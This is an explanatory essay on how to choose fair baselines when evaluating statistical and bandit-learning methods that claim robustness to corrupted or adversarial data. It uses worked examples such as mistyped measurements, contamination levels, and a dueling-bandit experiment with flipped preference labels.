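# Choosing fair baselines for methods that claim robustness to adversarial data

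## What does it mean to compare a robust method with an ordinary one?

A robust method is a statistical or machine-learning procedure that still gives usable results when part of its data is wrong. The errors may be accidental, such as typing mistakes, or they may come from an adversary, such as a firm that posts fake reviews of its competitors. To support a claim of robustness, researchers usually corrupt some data, run the new method and one or more older methods on it, and report which came closest to the right answer. The older methods are called baselines, and they are often ordinary methods, whose designers assumed that all the data would be sound. An example with ten numbers can illustrate most of the statistical ideas needed to interpret such a comparison.

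### One mistyped number

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, uses ten measurements from a 1905 study of two sleeping drugs. Each measurement is the difference between the drugs' effects on one patient's sleep. Two of the values are exactly 1.3, four are lower (0.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) and four are higher (1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6). Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. Besides the mean, Hampel tried ten summaries that resist outliers in some way, including the median, and all ten fell between 1.24 and 1.40.

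Now suppose a clerk types 46 instead of 4.6. The mean jumps to 5.72, more than twice the largest of the other nine readings. The median stays at 1.30 because it depends only on the two middle values. The 10% trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest readings and averages the other eight, stays at 1.40.

### How much the adversary may change

The standard description of such errors is the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964:

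X ~ (1−ε)P + εQ

Each observation X comes from P, the distribution of interest, with probability 1−ε, and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, called the corruption level. The number of observations from Q is therefore random. With ε = 0.1, a sample of ten contains one on average, but about a third of such samples contain none and about a quarter contain two or more. Hampel concluded from reports on engineering, medical and scientific records that 5 to 10% of wrong values is normal.

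Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger adversary. After n good points are drawn, the adversary inspects them, removes up to εn of its choice and replaces them with arbitrary points. According to *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), this adversary also knows the true model and the algorithm. The power to delete good points matters because an adversary with ε = 0.4 could replace the four smallest of the ten sleep readings with huge ones, raising the median from 1.30 to 3.5. If the four readings to be replaced were chosen at random, the median would usually move less.

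Where data arrive one at a time, researchers tend to use a count instead of a fraction. The main setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner chooses again and again among several options, called arms, and sees the reward only of the arm it chose. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, let an adversary alter the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and define the corruption level C as a sum over rounds:

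C = Σₜ maxₐ |altered reward of arm a in round t − true reward of arm a in round t|

Other papers count the corrupted rounds. The two conventions can differ a lot. If an adversary shifts one reward by 0.1 in each of 100 rounds, C is 10 when the shifts are summed and 100 when the rounds are counted. Di, He and Gu (2024) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* that the conventions coincide when the data are yes-or-no preferences, since flipping a label always changes it by exactly 1. Counts also suit public rankings. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) certifies that some orderings on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, would stay the same even with about 2,000 forged votes.

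Dividing C by the number of rounds gives something like ε, but the result doesn't show when the corruption occurs. Lykouris and colleagues show that an adversary can make a standard elimination algorithm permanently discard the best arm by corrupting only the opening rounds, and that the number of corrupted rounds grows with the logarithm of the total.

A corruption level is only part of a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what it can change and how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper concerns inputs that fool a finished classifier, but its argument for stating a threat model applies equally to corrupted training data, because without one no experiment could clearly contradict the claim of robustness. Two papers can use the same corruption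 level C but assume adversaries that know different things. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary knows the probability that the learner will choose each arm but must act before the learner draws one. In the model of Di and colleagues, the adversary sees which options the learner picked and what the honest answer was before deciding whether to flip that answer. An attack designed with knowledge of the method it targets is an adaptive attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and says that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

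### What protection buys and what it costs

Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define the breakdown point of an estimate as the smallest fraction of the sample that, if replaced with bad data, can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Replacing one point is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point for a sample of n points is 1/n, which shrinks to 0 as the sample grows. For the median they obtain ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 5/10 for the sleep data and close to 1/2 for any large sample. No estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a higher breakdown point.

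The breakdown point is a crude measure, since an estimate can be badly wrong while still finite. For example, the median of 3.5 above came from 40% corruption, which is below the breakdown point. The measure is also not very useful for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, because such rewards cannot make an average infinite. For bandits, it is more natural to measure how fast regret grows with C.

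Robust methods are usually less accurate than ordinary ones when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the best estimator for a given distribution divided by the variance of the estimator in question. On normally distributed data the mean is the best estimator, with an efficiency of 100%, while the median's is 2/π, or about 64%, in large samples. According to the textbook section *Robust estimators*, the variance of the trimmed mean at 10% trimming is only about 6% above the mean's, so its efficiency is about 94%. These rankings depend on the distribution. Hampel cites a calculation by John Tukey in which a tenth of the data comes from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. In that case the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, which is lower than the median's.

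Clean-data cost is how much worse a robust method does than an ordinary one when nothing is corrupted. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared a rule for discarding outliers to a householder's fire insurance. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance when every reading is sound, and the protection is the reduction in error when some are not. Whether the insurance is worthwhile also depends on how likely bad readings are. Clean-data cost also arises with bandit algorithms. The guarantee that Lykouris and colleagues prove for uncorrupted rewards is worse than that of UCB, a standard non-robust algorithm, by a factor of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

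How much a method gives up for robustness is partly a matter of choice. A Huber estimator's penalty grows with the square of the distance between an observation and the estimate up to a threshold δ, and linearly beyond it. *LARP* (2025) notes that the estimator approaches the median as δ goes to 0 and the mean as δ goes to infinity. Within this family, the difference between a robust method and an ordinary one is therefore a matter of degree, set by δ.

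### Kinds of baseline

Baselines can serve quite different purposes in an experiment. The table shows them applied to the sleep data with the mistyped 46, supposing that the trimmed mean, which is 1.40, is the new method being tested.

| Baseline | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | A method whose design assumes that no data are corrupted | Mean: 5.72 |
| Ablation | The new method with its robust component removed and everything else unchanged | Trimmed mean with no trimming, which is the mean: 5.72 |
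| Simple robust | An ordinary method with one standard protection, such as a median, trimming or clipping | Median: 1.30 |
| Existing robust rival | A method that others have already published for the same kind of corruption | Hodges–Lehmann estimator, the median of the averages of all pairs: 1.32 |
| Oracle | An ordinary method given only the uncorrupted data | Mean of the nine sound readings: 1.24 |

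One paper can contain all of these comparisons. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022) tests SVAM, a method that gives data points different weights and changes a scale parameter as it runs. One baseline is SVAM with the scale held fixed, an ablation that isolates the benefit of changing it. Another is ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood on all the points, and a third is maximum likelihood on only the clean points, which serves as the oracle. The paper also compares SVAM with two kinds of median for estimating a mean and with several published robust methods for regression.

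An oracle that averages only the clean points may set a target that no real method can reach. With clean normal data, the mean gets ever closer to the truth as the sample grows. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that contaminated data do not allow this, because the adversary can choose the bad points so that two different true means, separated by a distance proportional to the contaminated fraction ε, produce identical data. No algorithm can tell them apart, however much data it has. In small samples with many dimensions, ordinary sampling error can hide this limit. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, found several robust estimators that nearly matched the mean of the clean points when the adversary only added outliers.

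### Three claims from one results table

Suppose the inventor of the trimmed mean published a table with two rows, 5.72 for the mean and 1.40 for the new method, and noted that the sound readings average 1.24. Readers could take any of three claims from it:

- corruption harms ordinary methods;
- the new component (here, trimming) helps;
- the new method beats existing robust methods.

The table is good evidence that corruption harms the mean if the inventor also reports that the mean was 1.58 before the typing error. Without a run on clean data for comparison, a poor score might only reflect a hard problem or a poor method.

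The comparison with the mean also shows that trimming helps on these data, but only because the mean is a trimmed mean without the trimming. Few new methods reduce to their baseline so simply. The algorithm of Di and colleagues is for dueling bandits, in which the learner picks two options at a time and hears which one a person prefers. To resist flipped answers, it gives less weight to comparisons about which its current estimate is very uncertain. It also has a rule for choosing pairs, which includes a bonus for exploring unfamiliar ones. An ablation would set all the weights to 1 and keep that rule. An off-the-shelf dueling algorithm may differ in both the weights and the choice of pairs, so a win over it could come from either. A comparison with non-robust baselines can therefore support a claim about the robust component only if one of the baselines is an ablation.

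Beating the mean does not support the claim about existing robust methods. The trimmed mean is 0.16 from the oracle's answer, while the mean is 4.48 from it. But the median is only 0.06 away and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator 0.08, so the "new" method does worse than both on these ten readings. One sample cannot rank estimators, and the order may change on other data. Whatever their order, nearly any estimator that can withstand one wild value in ten would have beaten the mean here, so beating it does not show which of them is better. A larger typing error would widen the margin over the mean without adding any information about their order.

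Researchers still have decent reasons to choose non-robust baselines. Readers know how the mean or UCB behaves, so they can judge the result against something familiar. Showing that a popular method fails under attack is also useful, especially where nobody had checked. And ordinary methods have working code, which is less true of robust ones. Anderson and Phillips had to replace the "astronomical constants" in some theoretical algorithms with workable values of their own. One algorithm had been published without constants, so they had to borrow a threshold from another. A different method took about 18 minutes to process 500 points in 500 dimensions, while the mean takes a fraction of a millisecond.

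Sometimes no other robust method exists for the exact problem. The earlier robust dueling-bandit methods that Di and colleagues list assume a fixed, finite set of options and ignore context, such as the question a user has asked. One also assumes that the adversary acts before seeing which pair the learner picks. Researchers would have to extend these methods to run them on the newer problem, and a poor result might then be due to the extension. They can still compare the new method with an ablation, which requires only the new method's own code, or with an ordinary method that has a standard protection added.

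## How much of the advantage is decided before the experiment is run?

A larger typing error in the ten sleep readings would have increased the median's advantage over the mean. A more regular example shows exactly by how much.

Suppose an experimenter tests estimators on simulated data. Ninety percent of the observations come from the standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and the other 10% all equal a value m that the experimenter picks. The task is to estimate the mean of the clean data, which is 0, so an estimator's error equals its estimate. The sample is large enough that random variation is negligible, leaving only systematic error, or bias.

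### Deriving the three errors

The clean observations average 0 and the bad ones average m, so the mean of the whole sample is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × m = 0.1m.

The median is the value b that has half of all observations below it. As long as m is larger than b, everything below b is clean. Clean observations make up 0.9 of the sample, and a share Φ(b) of them lies below b, where Φ(b) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is less than b. Therefore

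0.9 × Φ(b) = 0.5, so b = Φ⁻¹(0.5/0.9) = Φ⁻¹(0.556) ≈ 0.14.

This equation does not contain m. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the general formula for a corruption level ε as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))). This is also the largest shift in the median that any contamination can cause, since the worst case puts all the bad observations on one side.

If m is large, the bad observations make up the top tenth of the data, and the 10% trimmed mean drops them all. It also drops the bottom tenth, which is entirely clean and contains one ninth of the clean data. The estimator therefore averages the clean observations above q = Φ⁻¹(1/9) ≈ −1.22. The mean of a standard normal variable above q is φ(q)/(1−Φ(q)), where φ is the density, so the estimate is 0.189/0.889 ≈ 0.21. The true mean is 0, and the estimate is too high because the trimming removes clean observations from the bottom but none from the top.

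| m | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median | Mean's error ÷ median's | Trimmed mean's error ÷ median's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 72 | 1.5 |
| 1000 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 716 | 1.5 |

### The headline ratio measures m

The median's advantage over the mean is 0.1m/0.14, or roughly 0.72m, where the experimenter chooses m. Raising m from 10 to 1000 increases the advantage from 7 times to about 700 times, although nothing about the median changes.

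This makes such ratios useless for comparing methods across papers. At m = 1000 the ordinary mean's error is about 470 times the trimmed mean's, while at m = 10 it is only 7 times the median's. A reader who saw the first result in one paper and the second in another might conclude that the trimmed mean was far better, although its error is 1.5 times the median's in both settings. Reporting squared errors, as many papers do, exaggerates the effect. The mean's squared error is about 50 times the median's at m = 10 and about 500,000 times at m = 1000, while the trimmed mean's is only 2.3 times the median's in both settings.

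The experimenter could also make the mean win by choosing a small m. At m = 1, the bad observations lie well inside the range of the clean ones, and the mean has the smallest error of the three. Its error stays below the median's until m reaches about 1.4 and below the trimmed mean's until m reaches about 2.

There is a limit to how much any method can improve on the median's guarantee. *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1993) cites Huber's 1964 result that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that shift along with the data. Diakonikolas and Kane's argument about identical data explains the limit. An adversary who controls 10% of the data can make populations centred at −0.14 and +0.14 indistinguishable, so every estimator is off by at least 0.14 for one of them. In this example, no new method can improve on the trimmed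 mean's guarantee of 0.21 by more than a factor of about 1.5, whereas there is no limit on how far it can beat the mean.

Against one particular attack, however, an estimator can do much better than its guarantee. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, simulated samples in which 20% of the observations were outliers, placed at a fixed distance above the largest clean observation. They included a Tukey estimator, which gives no weight at all to observations beyond a cut-off, here 4.685 standard deviations from the estimate. With 25 observations and the true standard deviation supplied, the biases were:

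| Distance above the largest clean observation | Mean | Median | Tukey estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.315 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.315 | 0.011 |

The median's bias is close to the 0.319 that the formula gives for ε = 0.2. The mean's bias is a fifth of the outliers' average position, so that position must have been about 2.9 in the first row and 4.9 in the second. Moving the outliers two units further out took them past the Tukey estimator's cut-off. The mean's bias went from 1.5 times the Tukey estimator's to about 90 times, and the Tukey estimator went from doing worse than the median to doing much better. Much of this improvement also depended on knowing the standard deviation. When Klooster and Nielsen estimated it from the contaminated sample instead, the Tukey estimator's bias in the second row rose to 0.306, about the same as the median's.

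Hampel describes a large simulation study at Princeton in the early 1970s in which rules that reject outliers outright did about as well as the best robust estimators when the gross errors were far from the other data. The rules did considerably worse when the distribution had only somewhat more weight in its flanks than a normal one. An experiment with only very distant outliers therefore favours methods that discard observations, and comparing those methods only with the mean would not reveal this.

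### What a clean column would add

None of the tables so far has a column for uncorrupted data. In the large-sample limit, that column would contain only zeros, because all of these estimators converge to the centre of clean normal data. In finite samples, however, robust estimators are less accurate than the mean on such data. The variance of the median of n observations is about 1/(4nf²), where f is the density at the centre. For N(0,1), f = 1/√(2π), so the variance is about π/(2n), compared with 1/n for the mean. Dividing the mean's variance by the median's gives the efficiency of 2/π, or 64%, mentioned earlier. With 100 clean observations, the typical error is 0.100 for the mean and 0.125 for the median, and the median needs about 157 observations to match the mean's accuracy.

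The 700-fold gain depends on m, but the 25% loss occurs whatever m is. If the real data contain no wild values, the user takes the loss and gains nothing.

Clean data also help to distinguish between robust methods. Martin and Zamar looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case bias at each level of efficiency, and found that raising efficiency from 64% to 90–95% adds relatively little to the bias. For example, the Huber estimator with its threshold at 1.345 standard deviations is 95% efficient, and its worst-case error at 10% corruption works out to about 0.18.

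| Estimator | Efficiency on clean normal data | Worst error with 10% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | Unlimited |
| Median | 64% | 0.14 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 94% | 0.21 |
| Huber, threshold 1.345 | 95% | 0.18 |

If a paper printed only the last column, the median would look like the best choice, but many users who saw both columns would probably prefer the Huber estimator.

The choice of normal data also favours the median, because a normal distribution is symmetric and its mean and median coincide. Waiting times often follow something closer to an exponential distribution, which is skewed. If its mean is 1, its median is 0.69, so the sample median misses the mean by 0.31 even without corruption. The 10% trimmed mean misses it by 0.17, and the ordinary mean has no bias. Theoretical rankings also depend on whether the clean data are assumed to be normal. According to *On the Optimality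 of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), the trimmed mean's bias is of the best possible order if the clean data are known only to have finite variance, but not if they are known to be normal.

### The amount of corruption

The median's advantage over the mean shrinks slightly as the fraction of bad data grows, from 0.79m at 1% corruption to 0.72m at 10% and 0.63m at 20%. More corruption increases both errors, but the median's grows a little faster.

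The trimmed mean's error depends heavily on the amount of corruption. If the experimenter raises the corruption from 10% to 11% but leaves the trimming at 10%, bad observations equal to 1% of the sample survive and make up 1/80 of what the estimator averages. Its error becomes about 0.21 + 0.0125m. At m = 1000 this is 12.7, while the median's error is 0.16, so one extra percentage point of corruption raises the ratio of the two errors from 1.5 to about 80. At 20% corruption and the same m, the trimmed mean's error is about 125, not far from the ordinary mean's 200.

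*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) states that, in general, if the number of observations trimmed from either end is smaller than the number of bad ones, a suitable contamination can push the estimate to infinity. Experimenters can trim too little by accident. The example assumed that exactly 10% of the sample was bad, but under the contamination model about half of all large samples would contain more. Anyone who uses a trimmed mean as a simple robust baseline should therefore trim somewhat more than the expected corruption, because otherwise the baseline can fail much as the mean does.

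### When the data are bounded

In all these examples the mean does badly because the experimenter can make m as large as they like. Many kinds of data do not allow this. Suppose we want to estimate the share of people who would say yes to a yes-or-no question, with answers coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Altering one answer changes the total by at most 1, so altering a fraction ε of the answers changes the mean by at most ε, or 0.1 with 10% corruption.

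No other estimator can guarantee an error of a smaller order than the ordinary mean's. The proof compares two populations, one with 40% yes answers and one with 60%. In a large sample from the first, an adversary who may alter a tenth of the answers changes noes to yeses until half the answers are yes. In a large sample from the second, the adversary changes yeses to noes until half are yes. The two altered samples look the same, so any estimator gives the same answer for both and is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. The ordinary mean is never off by more than that, apart from sampling error, so no estimator has a better guarantee against this adversary. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, prove their lower bound for bounded data in much the same way, using a pair of biased coins. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions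 from Batches* (2019) makes a similar argument and notes that the limit holds even with unlimited data.

Knowing the corruption level helps only a little when the adversary is weaker. In the contamination model, chance decides which answers are bad, and a statistician who knows that ε = 0.1 can subtract 0.05 from the mean and divide by 0.9. This reduces the worst-case error by a factor of 1.8, from 0.10 to 0.056, which is the best possible.

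The result extends to questions with more than two answers. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, studied estimating a whole distribution, such as each candidate's support in an election poll. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares. If s answers have non-zero probability, the expected error of the ordinary sample proportions is at most √(s/n) + 2ε, and every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a constant times √(s/n) + ε. So no method, even one given ε and s, can improve on the worst-case error of the sample proportions by more than a constant factor.

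The usual robust baselines can be poor choices for yes-or-no data. If 60% of people would say yes, the median answer is 1, an error of 0.4 even with no corruption. The 10% trimmed mean drops equal numbers of yeses and noes and returns 0.625. A new method that beat the median on such data would have shown very little, even though the median is a robust estimator. Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001), in *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, similarly found that the standard estimate for single yes-or-no observations, the mean, "cannot be improved on", although it can be when each observation is a count of successes in several trials.

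Counts allow improvement because they show which answers came from the same source. Suppose each of many sources sends 100 answers, and half of all honest answers are yes. Another 10% of the sources are malicious and always answer yes, so the mean of all the answers is 0.55. The honest sources' averages cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts a malicious source's average of 1 ten standard deviations away. This is nearly the earlier example with m = 10. The median of the sources' averages is off by 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.007, while the overall mean is off by 0.05, about 7 times as much. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved that an error of order ε/√k is achievable with batches of k answers. According to *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026), an estimator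 that ignores the batches cannot do better than the corrupted fraction, however many answers it has.

The case for the plain mean is also weaker when sources differ in reliability. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that if each observation's probability of being corrupt is known, averaging only the observations whose probability is below a suitable threshold is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1,000 of them have a 1% chance of being corrupt while 9,000 have a 50% chance. Corruption can shift the average of all 10,000 by about 0.45 but the average of the reliable 1,000 by only about 0.01, so the fair baseline here is the mean of the reliable answers.

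The range of the data relative to their spread limits the mean's error. If a sensor's readings must lie between 0 and 1, but its uncorrupted readings stay within about 0.01 of 0.5, a corrupted reading can still be 50 standard deviations away. In bandit problems, corrupted rewards can also change which arms a learner tries, so its regret can be large even though each reward is bounded.

### Choosing the settings

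In a study of prediction rather than corrupted data, *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) showed how the choice of data, baselines and reported results can make a method look better than it is. They invented a method called AINET by modifying the elastic net, a standard form of regression, in a way they did not expect to help. In a simulation they had registered in advance, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net. They then added a non-linear effect to the simulated data and made most variables irrelevant, until AINET beat ordinary logistic regression in some conditions. It still hardly improved on the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. They then made AINET look like an advance by reporting only the favourable conditions.

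This shows that such things can happen but doesn't measure how often they do, and Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do them with malicious intent. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) describes the pressure on method developers to show their methods in the best light. Dropping the elastic net is much like what a paper on robust estimation might do if it compared a new estimator with the mean and left out the median and the trimmed mean. Such a paper can report its data honestly and still give a margin of 700 times when the informative margin is 1.5 times.

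The size of the corruption, the fraction of the data corrupted, and whether the data are bounded largely determine the gap between a robust method and the mean before the experiment is run. If a paper reports these settings, readers can calculate the method's error from the improvement it claims. Suppose a new estimator's error is 50 times smaller than the mean's on normal data with 10% of the observations at m = 100. The mean's error must be 10, so the new estimator's is 0.2, which is about as good as the trimmed mean and worse than the median.

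## What does a comparison with only non-robust baselines show?

In a published bandit-learning experiment, Di and colleagues compared their robust dueling-bandit algorithm, RCDB, only with three non-robust algorithms. They took some care to give those algorithms a good chance of performing well, so the experiment is a useful test of how much this kind of comparison can show.

### Preferences that an adversary can flip

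In each of T rounds, the learner receives a label showing which of its two chosen options a person preferred. Di and colleagues describe each option by d numbers, called features, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner does not know the coefficients of this sum, which form a vector θ*. Option a beats option b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(reward of a − reward of b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

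If option a's reward is 0.8 higher than the other option's, a wins 69% of the time, so even honest labels often favour the worse option. In a contextual problem, the features can change from round to round. A round's regret is twice the best available reward minus the rewards of the two chosen options, so it is zero only if the learner picks the best option twice. The adversary may flip up to C labels over the whole run.

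An ordinary algorithm estimates θ* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. With a small stabilising term λθ, the estimate solves

λθ + Σᵢ (σ(zᵢ·θ) − oᵢ) zᵢ = 0,

where zᵢ is the difference between the features of the two options in round i, and oᵢ is the label, 1 or 0. Each comparison pulls the estimate along its own zᵢ, and a flip reverses the pull. One flip does little harm if the learner has already made many comparisons in that direction, but it can do a lot if the learner has made few.

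### How RCDB limits the damage of each flip

RCDB multiplies each comparison's term in this equation by a weight

wᵢ = min(1, α/uᵢ), where uᵢ = √(zᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ zᵢ).

The matrix Vᵢ accumulates the comparisons made before round i, so the uncertainty uᵢ is large for a pair unlike any the learner has already compared. Comparisons with uncertainty below the threshold α keep their full weight, and the others receive less weight.

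Leaving aside a constant discussed below, the threshold is α = √d/C, which is about 0.05 for d = 5 and C = 45. A comparison with an uncertainty of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.1. Measured on the same scale as the uncertainty, a flipped label can shift the estimate by at most wᵢuᵢ, which never exceeds α. All C flips together can shift it by at most Cα = √d, however large C is. Random noise in uncorrupted labels already causes an error of about this order, so the adversary can do little more than double it. Uncorrupted comparisons of unfamiliar pairs also count for less, which slows learning.

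To choose a pair, RCDB adds up the two estimated rewards and a bonus of β times the pair's uncertainty, and takes the pair with the highest total. The number β, called the confidence radius, is an upper limit on the estimate's error. Di and colleagues show that each round's regret is at most 2βuᵢ. With β of order √d, the rounds with full weight contribute regret of order d√T, and the rounds with reduced weight contribute dβ/α, which is of order dC. This gives the bound

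regret ≤ order of d√T + dC,

ignoring logarithms and a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope that σ can have over the possible reward differences. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order on every problem of this kind.

The term d√T is the ordinary cost of learning, and dC is the extra cost of corruption. They are equal when C = √T.

### The experiment

Di and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds with five features. The 32 options were all the vectors whose five entries are +1/√5 or −1/√5. For each run they drew θ* at random and scaled it to length 2. The adversary had C = 45 flips, which is √2,000 rounded up and amounts to 2.25% of the labels. It used them in one of four ways:

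- The greedy attack flips every label in the first 45 rounds.
- The random attack flips each label with a fixed probability until the 45 flips run out.
- The "adversarial" attack flips only labels that agree with the more likely outcome.
- The misleading attack picks one inferior option and makes it win its comparisons.

The greedy attack wastes some of its flips. If all the early pairs differed in reward by 0.8, about 14 of the 45 honest labels would favour the worse option, and flipping them would help the learner. The adversarial attack does not flip such labels, so its flips would last about 65 rounds, and every label in those rounds would favour the worse option.

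The three baselines differ in how they choose pairs. MaxInP keeps a set of options that could still be the best and picks the two whose difference is most uncertain. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) introduced CoLSTIM, which adds random noise to the estimated rewards, picks the option with the highest result, and pairs it with its strongest competitor. MaxPairUCB maximises the same kind of total as RCDB. All three use ordinary maximum likelihood, and Bengs and colleagues assume in their analysis that every label follows the preference model.

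RCDB had the lowest regret, averaged over 10 runs, under all four attacks. CoLSTIM came closest under the greedy and random attacks but appeared the most vulnerable to the misleading attack. Di and colleagues then repeated the greedy attack with 20 to 200 flips. RCDB's regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips and stayed well below the other methods' regret.

At C = 45, the two terms of RCDB's bound are almost equal (224 and 225), so the main experiment uses about as much corruption as possible without more than doubling the bound's value on clean data. The runs with up to 200 flips are a harder test, since the corruption term reaches 1,000 at 200 flips.

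None of the reported runs has C = 0, so the regret curves do not separate the regret caused by the attacks from the regret that learning incurs without them. They also do not show how much regret RCDB's protection adds on clean data. A user who prepares for 45 flips when there are none still gets a regret guarantee no better than d√T + 45d, and the early comparisons still count for less.

### Evidence that the weights help

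The strongest part of the experiment is the comparison with MaxPairUCB, an algorithm for uncorrupted preferences from *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023). RCDB uses MaxPairUCB's rule for choosing pairs. If every weight in RCDB were set to 1, the two algorithms would differ only in how they set their confidence radius. MaxPairUCB is therefore nearly an ablation of RCDB, and RCDB's win over it is decent evidence that the weights help. A win over MaxInP or CoLSTIM is harder to interpret, because those algorithms also choose pairs differently.

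This evidence is stronger because Di and colleagues tuned the baselines separately for each attack, while RCDB used one setting for all four. An ordinary algorithm in real use would not have this advantage, since nobody would know the attack in advance. But RCDB had a different advantage, because they calculated its setting from the true number of flips.

More runs would make the evidence firmer. The 2023 paper averaged 128 runs of 4,000 rounds on a similar problem with five features and 32 options. All else being equal, an average over 10 runs has a standard error about 3.6 times as large. That paper also found that its own algorithm, VACDB, had lower average regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB. VACDB already gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, though its purpose in doing so is to exploit differences in label noise. It would have been an interesting baseline under attack,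 but Di and colleagues did not include it in the RCDB experiment.

### How easily ordinary bandit algorithms fail

Before this experiment, theorists knew that a small amount of corruption can ruin an ordinary bandit algorithm. For example, Lykouris and colleagues described such an attack on elimination algorithms. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved a similar result for UCB, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Their attacker tries to make the learner choose a particular inferior arm, the target, without knowing any arm's true average reward.

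The attacker does nothing when the learner picks the target. When the learner picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. UCB then concludes that the target is best and returns to the other arms only rarely, so the attacker rarely has to act. If there are K arms and the noise in the rewards has standard deviation s, UCB picks the target in all but at most

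(K − 1)(2 + 9(s²/Δ₀²) log T)

rounds with high probability, where Δ₀ is part of the margin and the attacker's to choose. The total change to the rewards also grows only with the logarithm of T.

For example, suppose there are two arms and a million rounds, and the gap between the arms, the noise and Δ₀ all equal 1. With 95% probability, UCB picks the worse arm in all but about 126 rounds, and the attacker changes the rewards by no more than about 500 in total. The learner's regret is then nearly a million, though the attacker changed the rewards in only about one round in 8,000. Jun and colleagues prove a similar result for ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average so far but sometimes picks one at random.

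*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) adds a lower bound on the corruption needed to attack UCB, and an attack that nearly matches it. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy. But randomness doesn't always protect an algorithm, since CoLSTIM randomises its first choice and still did badly under the misleading attack.

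These theorems do not directly predict the results for RCDB's baselines. The attacker of Jun and colleagues can change a numerical reward by any amount, whereas RCDB's adversary can only flip labels. The guarantee is also uninformative for an experiment as small as RCDB's. With 32 arms, 2,000 rounds and Δ₀ equal to the noise, the formula allows 2,182 rounds on other arms, more than the whole run. For a useful guarantee, an attacker would need a larger margin and larger changes to the rewards. The experiment therefore adds to the theorems by showing that 45 flips can do visible harm in a short run.

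Nobody familiar with this literature expects a non-robust algorithm to withstand a targeted attack, so beating one is only a minimum requirement for a robust algorithm.

### Robust rivals that could have been run

Many robust bandit algorithms have appeared since 2018, and their guarantees have improved a great deal. Di and colleagues list the bound of Lykouris and colleagues as K^1.5 × C√T, ignoring logarithms. Here the corruption C multiplies the regret from learning, so doubling C doubles the whole bound. Gupta, Koren and Talwar reduced this in 2019 to √(KT) + KC, where corruption only adds to that regret. In 2022, He and colleagues obtained d√T + dC for contextual problems with numerical rewards, using uncertainty weights much like those that RCDB later adapted to preferences.

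Much of this work extends robustness to a new type of problem. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), for instance, lists robust algorithms for ordinary, linear, graph-based and dueling bandits. It then presents what it describes as the first robust algorithm for cascading bandits, in which a user scans a ranked list and clicks the first attractive item.

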